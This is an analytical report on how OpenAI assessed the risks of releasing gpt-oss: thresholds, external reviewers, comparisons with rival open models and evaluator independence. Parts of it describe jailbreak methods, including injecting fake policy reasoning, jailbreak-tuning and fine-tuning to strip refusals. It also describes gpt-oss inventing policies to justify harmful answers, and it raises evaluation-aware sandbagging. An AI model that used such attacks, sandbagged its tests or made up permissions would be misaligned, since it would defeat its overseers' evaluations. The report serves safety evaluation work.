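The outside reviewers said that ProtocolQA covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, and so recommended dropping it from the threshold. OpenAI refused, replying that the test provided a "unique safety signal", that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were outside the scope of the release.

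Whether keeping ProtocolQA made the assessment stricter depends on how OpenAI combines its test results. Adding a test can make the assessment stricter if a model counts as High once it beats the experts on any test, but more lenient if it has to beat them on every test. OpenAI has not published its rule, but o3 beat the experts on three tests and still stayed below High, so one such result is evidently not enough. If the rule is closer to requiring every test, keeping ProtocolQA favoured release, because without it o3 would have been above the expert baseline on all three remaining tests. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added after the reviewers asked for more checks, had a similar effect, because o3 is below the experts there too.

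Troubleshooting is a real obstacle for a novice, so OpenAI may have kept ProtocolQA for that reason and not to get the answer it wanted. Someone who can't work out why a culture died will probably fail, however much they have read, and an assessment that didn't test this skill would be worse. But passing the test should count for as much as failing it. Outsiders could check whether it did if OpenAI had published in advance what it would do if a model scored above the experts.

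The result also depends on which expert score the developer uses for comparison. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model in OpenAI's comparison scored higher than a strong expert, but none scored higher than the experts' most common answers. OpenAI could therefore describe the same model as above or below expert level. Neither comparison directly measures how much a model helps a novice, which is the criterion in the definition of High.

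According to METR, OpenAI also corrected ProtocolQA during the assessment, because an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, and then retested all the models. The correction may explain why Stein-Perlman, before the gpt-oss release, wrote that o3 matched or beat the experts on every test with an expert score, while METR counted an exception.

OpenAI also blocked websites where a model with a browser could look up the original procedures. This lowers scores, but it is consistent with the definition of High, which is based on how much a model helps beyond the tools available in 2021. Anyone could look up a published procedure in 2021, so a model that finds one online adds little.

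### Thresholds that only OpenAI knows

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it uses a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR raised the matter again after the study came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not reveal the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

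Pre-registering a threshold means writing down the pass mark before seeing the results. It prevents a company from looking at a score of 52 and then deciding that the danger starts at 55. But outsiders get little reassurance from a pass mark that only the company has seen, since they can't tell whether it changed or whether it was sensible to begin with. METR would ideally like developers to publish fixed thresholds and not update them for each new model. Because new tests keep replacing old ones, METR suggests as a compromise that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

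OpenAI has published part of its method for deciding that a result is low enough: it calls a strong expert's score on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold". It has not published the rule for combining several such results into a verdict, or how far the Safety Advisory Group can depart from that rule.

There is a reasonable case for leaving some room for judgement. A test can have faults that nobody notices until a model has taken it, as happened with ProtocolQA, and a rigid rule would force OpenAI to act on a score it knew to be wrong. Publishing a threshold could also tempt a company to train a model to score just below it. Neither argument justifies withholding the thresholds from reviewers who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, as METR had.

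Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, argues that other companies' reports also mostly fail to explain why the published scores indicate safety. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous knowledge of biological and similar weapons, but it published only six multiple-choice results in that area, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so the comparison did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. OpenAI's comparison with o3 is more logical, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be safe, but it still does not show where the danger begins.

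His other complaint is weak elicitation. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with more effort, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind recalculated its result on an AI research test to allow the model several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked striking examples, because companies publish too little for a systematic study. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, as he accepts, but Meta's tests gave no reason to believe that.

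OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, published two months after his post, is a good answer to the complaint about elicitation because OpenAI worked hard to get high scores. But OpenAI did not reveal what score would have stopped the release, so the work is a poor answer to the complaint about explanation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares companies' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, is milder in tone but also calls for more openness where developers' reporting is still limited.

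Another problem with the High threshold in cybersecurity is that OpenAI defines it mainly by what a model can automate, such as a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, calls this vague and points out that AI could make human hackers much more productive before it automates their work. A model that did this might stay below High while helping skilled attackers do a great deal of damage. This is a serious gap because Wallace and colleagues worry most about skilled attackers.

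### The comparison with rival open models

Since OpenAI defines High capability in biology relative to the tools available in 2021, the release of a strong rival model in 2025 doesn't affect whether gpt-oss counts as High. The comparison with rivals measures how much more an attacker could do with gpt-oss than with the models already available. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company can do so little about an open-weight model after publication. Used this way, the comparison is an additional test that a model below High could still fail.

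At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored slightly higher than R1 on SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI might at that stage have had to decide whether this was a significant advance. It had not published a figure for what would count as significant.

Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out during the assessment, and OpenAI added them. SecureBio had already finished its work, so OpenAI itself compared them with gpt-oss. It found them competitive and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That conclusion comes from OpenAI alone, as SecureBio's outside tests had shown gpt-oss somewhat ahead of the best open model they included.

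OpenAI's choices affected the apparent size of the added risk in different directions.

| OpenAI's choice | Effect on the apparent added risk |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rivals | Too high |
| Gave gpt-oss a browser but tested the rivals without one in its own biology tests | Too high |
| Added two newer rivals during the assessment | Lower, but correctly so if they were as capable as OpenAI found |
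| Looked for a close rival on each test separately | Too low, if an attacker would use only one model |
| Treated test scores as the only difference between models | Unclear |

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the rival models could do at worst. They expect most differences in the set-up to have favoured gpt-oss, which makes them more confident when a rival matches it. This argument is sound, and the rivals came close on most of the tests without the harmful training that gpt-oss was given. With that training, they might have equalled or overtaken it.

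If the same omission made the rival models look safer than they were, gpt-oss added less to the total risk than the scores indicated, but the total was also higher than anyone had measured.

Adding the newer models was right, because an attacker in August 2025 could download them. But it also made the result depend on timing. The same gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance a few months earlier, and a company that is unsure about a release can wait for someone else to publish a comparable model.

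Comparing models test by test is more questionable. Suppose one rival scores 60 in virology and 40 in troubleshooting, another scores 40 and 60, and a new model scores 60 in both. On each test some rival matches the new model, but neither matches it overall. An attacker could switch between the two rivals, but would need to know which is better at each task. OpenAI acknowledges that no single open model was consistently the best in biology.

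On TroubleshootingBench, both the original gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version scored higher than all three rival models, and Wallace and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. gpt-oss still scored below the experts, but it advanced what an open model could do in the skill that was hardest for these models.

### How small steps add up

The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that if attackers can already download an equally good model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives other people of its benefits. OpenAI reports, for example, that gpt-oss-120b nearly matches o3 on realistic health conversations, and it suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out hosted models. Greenblatt expected the release to help safety researchers.

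The usual objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. If the best open model scored 50 on a biology test and serious danger began at 65, five companies could reach that level by each publishing a model three points better than the last.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Distance to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | – | 15 |
| First | 53 | 3 | 12 |
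| Second | 56 | 3 | 9 |
| Third | 59 | 3 | 6 |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 3 |
| Fifth | 65 | 3 | 0 |

Each company can truthfully report that its model is only slightly better than what people already have. Three points is the low end of gpt-oss's lead over R1 on SecureBio's tests. Some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error of several points, so a company might not be able to tell a three-point gain from no gain. The public still ends up with a model at the threshold, though no company had to justify the full 15-point increase.

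A company can use marginal risk to decide when to stop only if it knows at which scores the danger rises, and it needs the same knowledge to set an absolute threshold. A defender of marginal risk could correctly reply that scores are not the same as danger. If most of the danger arises between 62 and 65, the fifth release adds most of the risk, and a company that measured the risk properly would stop there. But if the danger rises evenly, each release adds only a fifth of it, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

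A fixed baseline would solve much of the problem. If every company compared its model with the 50 points at the beginning, the fifth company would have to report a gain of 15. OpenAI's definition of High in biology uses a baseline that stays at 2021 however many models come out, but the comparison with rivals has no fixed baseline.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because otherwise a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any single large jump. They also expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace, and that developers will then need new safeguards, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

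Greenblatt's view of the release depended on the same distinction. He thought the tests showed fairly strongly that gpt-oss was not much better in biology than other open models, but that they did not rule out High capability. He considered the overall level of risk more important, because developers who compare themselves only with one another can end up in a race to the bottom. He still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to save more lives than it took in the long run, though his rough guess was that it would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism, averaged over all possible outcomes. His support therefore shouldn't be read as agreement that the risk was low.

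Competitors can also influence how OpenAI treats a model that does reach High. When the company published its framework, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's precautions do achieve less when others take none, but if several companies adopt similar clauses, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

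### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI still bases its decisions on the 2025 Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The larger change came with Astra, a hosted model with advanced hacking abilities. The framework has a second threshold, Critical, above High. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it tightened its controls before it was certain. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it had rated Critical.

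OpenAI held itself to a stricter standard with Astra than with gpt-oss. It released gpt-oss after concluding that the model did not reach High, but it restricted work on Astra because it could not exclude Critical. Under the stricter standard, o3 would have been a doubtful basis for comparison. Stein-Perlman argued that o3's biology scores certainly did not seem to rule out dangerous abilities, and if o3 was possibly High, OpenAI could not have shown that a model was safe by finding it slightly weaker than o3.

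OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also wrote that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current framework, which it promised to revise. By November it had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these changes and confirms that the company held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

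Delays like these cost OpenAI money, so they are good evidence that its internal standards sometimes stop a release. They are weaker evidence about open-weight models, because the case for publishing weights depends almost entirely on what the model can do, and so on the thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group's role is also less clear than it was for gpt-oss. OpenAI now writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so the group may not see every case.

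In December OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits, under which companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI favours basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. It has published its own models' results, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, since removing refusals and adding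 a browser have little to do with how well a model predicts text.

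## What invited external reviewers can see, change and say

OpenAI judged the gpt-oss results itself, but before the release it invited outsiders to examine its methods. METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang proposed changes to the malicious fine-tuning and the tests, and OpenAI acted on half of their proposals. Their review does not amount to outside approval of the release, and METR states that it did not evaluate the merits of publishing the weights.

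### What "external review" can mean

Suppose a developer gives its model a biology test, reports that the model scored 40 and human experts scored 55, and concludes that it can safely publish the weights. In a methodology review, an outsider studies the test's design to judge whether it measures the right skill and is scored fairly. In independent testing, the outsider tests the model directly, either repeating the developer's test or choosing different ones. In a review of the release decision, the outsider judges whether a score of 40 on this test justifies publishing the weights.

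The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, draws similar distinctions in a report on its members' practices. It notes that a methodology review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. In the example, a fault in the marking software might have turned a score of 60 into 40, and an outsider who had only read the test's design would not know. Independent testers could find the fault by repeating the test, but they need access to the model, time and computing power, and the quality of their work depends heavily on their skill.

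The forum calls a review of the reasoning behind a release a "holistic review". The reviewer looks for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence as proof of safety or underestimating attackers. Both mistakes are especially harmful with an open-weight model. But the reviewer works from documents that describe how the developer meant its tests and safeguards to work, which may differ from how they worked in practice.

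METR, Kang and SecureBio reviewed the methodology of the gpt-oss study, and SecureBio also tested the model. OpenAI alone made the release decision.

### What the gpt-oss reviewers received

OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The results and transcripts came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm. The reviewers also had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's authors. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

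OpenAI had good reason to ask early, since a methodology review is most useful while the developer can still change the design, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. But this meant METR gave its advice on a trial run with a different model. Although METR later checked the published paper to see what OpenAI had changed, it couldn't tell from the paper whether the training of gpt-oss had gone as planned.

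OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to improve elicitation or add tests, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. According to METR, an earlier version of the guidelines had also invited proposals for safeguards.

The deadline excluded some of the best ways to settle the biggest uncertainties, although most product launches have deadlines and they keep advice practical. For example, testing whether novices do better laboratory work with the model's help would mean recruiting people and supervising them for weeks. Further pre-training on specialised biology texts, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge leaving out, might also have taken too long. A reviewer who thought OpenAI needed either of these before release could not have recommended it under the guidelines. The number of recommendations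 OpenAI adopted is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers thought the assessment was good enough.

METR's task was also narrow because OpenAI asked whether its reasons for the danger thresholds were clear, but not whether they were right.

OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) why it chose a methodology review for gpt-oss over independent tests. It says few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for large-scale malicious fine-tuning, so outsiders who tried it would probably have learned little about the worst case.

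This is a fair point about the training, but a weaker argument against independent testing, because a developer can do the training itself and give outsiders the resulting model. OpenAI did this with SecureBio, which tested a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on fixed question sets, long biological design tasks and tasks the model had to carry out as an agent. OpenAI describes no comparable outside test of the copy it trained for hacking. The outside evidence on gpt-oss is therefore much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

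### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. METR says OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17, but the table in METR's account adds up to 8.

METR's request for clear criteria for the High threshold probably explains the difference between OpenAI's count and METR's. OpenAI lists the request as implemented, while METR calls it "partially addressed" and leaves it out of its total. Including it would bring METR's count to 9.

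The counts also conflict in another way. Subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's should leave the recommendations that SecureBio and Kang made.

| | Recommendations | Acted on | Urgent | Urgent and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers, by OpenAI's count | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR alone, by its own count | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Remainder for SecureBio and Kang | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The counts imply that SecureBio and Kang made six urgent recommendations but only five in total, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or classed some of METR's as urgent when METR had not. Neither OpenAI nor METR explains the mismatch.

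The discrepancies are small, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead. But even when everyone agrees on the count, an adoption rate is a poor measure of a review because it gives a request for a clearer explanation the same weight as a request for a new test. Of the 11 recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt, the model card describes only three, all of them urgent, and gives reasons for rejecting them. METR reports, however, that OpenAI explained its decisions on METR's proposals to METR directly.

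### What the review improved

OpenAI's reassuring conclusion about biology rested mainly on gpt-oss's difficulty in finding errors in laboratory procedures, and the most valuable changes concerned that skill. METR asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, the existing test of the skill. OpenAI added a set of biology procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. The extra training gave gpt-oss a better chance of reaching expert level, so its failure to do so is stronger evidence for OpenAI's conclusion.

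METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA. A test based on published procedures may be contaminated, because the model may have seen them in training and can recall the correct version. OpenAI responded by adding TroubleshootingBench, whose unpublished procedures come from scientists' own laboratory work. Scientists who adapted a procedure from a publication had to change several steps.

Other changes made the results easier to interpret. OpenAI replaced an outdated version of SecureBio's virology test and explained how it had calculated the experts' scores. At METR's request, it published refusal figures from before and after the fine-tuning, and separated refusals from other failures.

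In at least one case the improvement was smaller than OpenAI's list suggests. OpenAI reports that it added charts showing how results improve with more attempts, for both biology and hacking. METR found such charts for only one test, though it still counted the recommendation as implemented.

One of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. Another was to improve elicitation by letting the model make several attempts throughout the tests and keeping the best. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little gain from extending it to the rest. That was plausible, since a similar method had added only a few points in hacking, but OpenAI did not measure the effect on the remaining tests.

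The remaining proposal that OpenAI rejected concerned attackers who combine models. A hosted model may be better at biology but refuse the dangerous steps. An attacker could use it for everything that looks innocent and turn to an open-weight model for the rest. The reviewers proposed a calculation to estimate how far an open model could fill these gaps. OpenAI replied that, with one exception, hosted models did not refuse the harmless questions its tests use in place of dangerous ones, so the calculation would show little. That is a good reason not to do the calculation with those tests, but a real attacker would have to ask for things that hosted models do refuse, so OpenAI's reply leaves this danger unmeasured.

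### What METR could publish

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. Its discussion of the request for clear threshold criteria had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential.

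METR's claim that its conclusions stayed the same is fairly credible. In its published account, METR criticises OpenAI for keeping its thresholds private and discloses the edit. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please OpenAI would have done neither. OpenAI deserves some credit for approving the criticism. But the edit removed information about the most disputed part of the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the draft's criteria were clearer or vaguer than those in the final paper, or simply different.

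A right of approval also makes it hard to interpret a reviewer's silence. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, which require them to get written approval before publishing their work. The agreements also class the assessor's work and the agreement's terms as confidential, so an assessor whose report OpenAI blocked might be unable to say so. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so the terms for gpt-oss may have differed, and there is no evidence that it blocked a report on the model.

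Such terms create a particular problem for open-weight models. One excerpt exempts results from models that OpenAI has made generally available, so a reviewer could discuss the released gpt-oss fairly freely. But OpenAI never released the versions it trained to be harmful, so a reviewer would need its approval to discuss results from them, even after the release of gpt-oss. Those results matter most for judging the worst case. Under the same excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

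OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Both are legitimate aims, especially when a report could help someone make a weapon, but a developer can achieve them without a general right to approve what reviewers publish. It could, for example, have the right to remove trade secrets and dangerous details but not unfavourable findings.

### Outside testing of other open models

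Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and planned to publish the weights within two weeks, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the weights came out after about two weeks, and that the company says it spent this time evaluating the model's safety and strengthening its protections. Before the wider launch, Z.AI had given the model to security partners it had vetted.

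There was good reason to involve security specialists. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, and found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them rated medium or high severity. ilsoftware.it cautions that these are the company's own results and have not been independently certified. If they are accurate, the model could help both people who repair software and people who attack it.

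The partners could work with the model Z.AI intended to publish, whereas METR's advice on gpt-oss began with results from o4-mini. The period of hosted access also gave Z.AI a chance to notice problems while it could still keep the weights private. But Z.AI announced its timetable before finishing the evaluations, which would have made a delay more embarrassing.

Outsiders know much more about the review of gpt-oss than about that of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, describe the order of the steps in GLM-5.3's release, but their description does not include the names of the partners who tested the model or what they found. Elsewhere in the same framework, they argue that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and that developers should test for the worst case with adversarial fine-tuning. Their description of the release does not show that the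 partners had this access or ran these tests. Without those details, knowing that partners tested GLM-5.3 should change an outsider's estimate of the risk only slightly.

It is less clear how much outside testing Meta's and Google's open-weight models had before release. Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer includes scores on SecureBio's tests, but using an outsider's tests is not the same as an outside assessment, because the developer still decides how to run them. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers independent external testing, but Argon is a hosted model, not one of Google's open-weight Gemma models.

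### Conditions for independence

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed embedding outside evaluators in their companies. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard from the forum, which is an association of evaluators, and has published its own principles, which go further. The table checks the cases above against five conditions drawn from these documents and related proposals.

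| Condition | METR's review of gpt-oss | SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss | Partners' tests of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | No, documents and transcripts | Yes, including a version trained for harm | Yes, under controlled conditions |
| Enough time | Limited to what OpenAI could change in 14 business days | Unclear | Unclear |
| Payment that doesn't depend on the findings | Yes, under OpenAI's stated policy | Yes, under OpenAI's stated policy | Unclear |
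| Freedom to publish | Partial, with OpenAI's approval | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reviewer not chosen by the developer | No | No | No |

SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received and for how long, and says publicly if this access was not enough. For an open-weight model, evaluators should ideally also get the weights, so they can fine-tune the model in ways the developer did not consider. A company that plans to publish the weights has less reason to worry about theft, although it could no longer cancel the release if they leaked before testing was complete.

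Payment is harder to get right. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, in money or credit for using its models, regardless of the results. Some assessors decline it. SecureBio accepts funding for some assessments and discloses in its public reports whether it did. The signatories of the open letter would go further and rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company.

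Even a flat fee leaves the evaluator hoping for more work. The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report favourably even without a bonus, because the plants could hire someone else next time. An AI evaluator that takes no money has a similar problem, since it needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, in which evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess because there are no uniform rules.

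In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 does nothing about this pressure. He also finds that its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who writes a favourable report because the company's founder has offered him a well-paid job.

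His example doesn't show that any real evaluator has softened a finding, and METR's public criticism of OpenAI is some evidence against such a sweeping view. But he is right that disclosure has limits. If an evaluator discloses a conflict of interest, readers know to be careful, but they still can't tell whether the conflict changed the result. A rule against moving directly between an evaluator and a company it has recently assessed would address part of the problem, but would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

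Pooled funding would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one company. Tech Policy Press' 2025 proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, calls on leading AI companies to pay into a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The forum is a weak choice because its members are developers, who might share an interest in lenient tests. A fund would also have to choose its evaluators independently, or companies could still favour the ones they liked.

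SecureBio's principles on publication are stricter than the terms in OpenAI's excerpts. Developers can see a report in advance and identify confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR similarly disclosed the edit to its account of gpt-oss, but OpenAI could still have withheld approval.

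Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are free to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak to evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make external reviews less useful, because employees often know about problems that don't appear in the documents a company shares.

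The developer chose the reviewers in every case here, which is the usual arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a separate body to handle accreditation and funding instead. A company that chooses its reviewers can benefit without asking for leniency, because it can invite back those whose demands were easiest to meet.

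Using several reviewers makes this harder, particularly if the public can see where they disagree, as the open letter recommends. OpenAI used three reviewers for gpt-oss but reported their recommendations as a single unattributed list, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the reviewers disagreed.

Random assignment, which was part of the reform in Gujarat, would prevent developers from choosing their own reviewers. The main practical obstacle is a shortage of qualified reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few people know both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity. If only two or three teams are qualified to test a model for biological risks, a company will soon know all of them, and each team will know that it will probably be assigned to that company again.

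## What outsiders find once the weights are public

OpenAI invited reviewers to examine its gpt-oss study, but they could recommend only what the company could finish within 14 business days. Anyone who doubts the study today can download the model, test it for as long as they like and retrain it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as an example of a release that let independent researchers study the safety of a model nearly as good as the best closed ones.

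If outsiders find that the developer underestimated a danger, it is too late to withdraw the model. The developer can only assess its next model better, while defenders prepare for the danger.

Outsiders can sometimes test a model shortly before its weights come out, but their access may be limited. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, while Moonshot could still have cancelled that release, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities. But the two bodies say the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on a single benchmark.

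### OpenAI's public challenge

On the day it published gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Entrants had three weeks to find new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. The suggested topics, according to Infosecurity Magazine, included deception, sabotage, hidden goals and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. Judges from several laboratories, including OpenAI, scored the entries on how severe, widespread, new and reproducible the flaws were. MCML, a German research centre whose team placed in the top 20 of more than 600, reported in its announcement *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) that the contest attracted over 5,900 participants.

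Several of the entries that participants have described get the model to break its rules. gpt-oss-20b often reasons about OpenAI's policy before it answers a doubtful request. One team added made-up reasoning about an invented policy to the user's message, and measurements inside the model showed that it treated this text much like its own reasoning. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, another entrant, ndurner, picks this project as a favourite and notes that the finding also applied to o4-mini. OpenAI can fix o4-mini on its own servers, but every downloaded copy of gpt-oss-20b keeps the weakness.

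Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, noticed something similar outside the contest. After trying to break gpt-oss-20b for about 15 hours, they judged it exceptionally robust against attacks that use prompts alone. When the model did comply with a harmful request, it sometimes invented a policy that permitted the answer.

Evidence that the smaller model's refusals are strong, or that a clever prompt can defeat them, doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High capability. In its study, OpenAI assumed that attackers could remove the refusals completely and measured what the larger model could do without them.

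Two of the entries come closer to it. ndurner presented results on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model that recognises a test does worse on purpose. If gpt-oss-120b had done this in OpenAI's biology tests, its scores would be too low. Holistic AI (2025), a company that won one of the ten $50,000 awards, compared attacks on the model alone with attacks on it while it worked as an agent. It claims that the second approach exposes flaws that nobody could find before, but it sells AI governance services and so has a reason to advertise such a result. Both entries are reasons to repeat OpenAI's tests on the larger model with better tools, but neither measures dangerous ability.

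### What academic tampering studies add

An outsider would have to retrain the model to challenge OpenAI's conclusion directly. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a standard set of tools for such experiments and tests nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with extra defences. The most severe attack was usually "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful training examples with prompt tricks. Defences that developers add when training a model to behave well mostly failed.

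The researchers also compared how well base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and finished models resist tampering. One type may resist it better than the other, but which type does so differs between Llama 3 and Qwen3. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence that held in another company's model will hold in its own.

*TamperBench* supports OpenAI's assumption that a determined attacker can remove a model's refusals. But its tests mainly measure whether an altered model will comply with harmful requests, while OpenAI's conclusion depends on how useful the answers would be. To check that conclusion, an outsider would have to train gpt-oss-120b in biology or hacking and then compare it with experts or with o3, which none of the tests described here did.

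### How CAISI scored gpt-oss

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, earns nothing from a model's release. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. In December it compared the gpt-oss results with those of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the scores on two hacking tests, in per cent.

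| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |

The scores fit OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was well short of the best hosted models in hacking, since GPT-5 beat it by more than 20 points on both tests. On Cybench, though, gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4, one of the leading closed models of 2025. The table doesn't include o3, so readers can't use it to check the comparison with that model. The scores also don't show what gpt-oss could do after harmful training.

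DeepSeek R1-0528 was among the leading open-weight models when gpt-oss came out, and gpt-oss beat it by 6 points on one hacking test and 14 on the other. These scores don't contradict OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open models could do, because that claim was about biology. But they suggest that gpt-oss advanced open models more in hacking than in biology, at least compared with DeepSeek's models.

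Although CAISI has no commercial stake in gpt-oss, it is not a neutral party when it compares American models with Chinese ones. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the DeepSeek evaluation, the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." A bias of this kind would tend to raise gpt-oss's scores relative to DeepSeek's. Because a higher hacking score suggests more potential for misuse, the bias would make gpt-oss look more dangerous. It could therefore explain the finding that gpt-oss had advanced on DeepSeek's models, unless CAISI was careful in its methods, and the scores alone can't settle whether it was.

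### When outsiders got more out of a test

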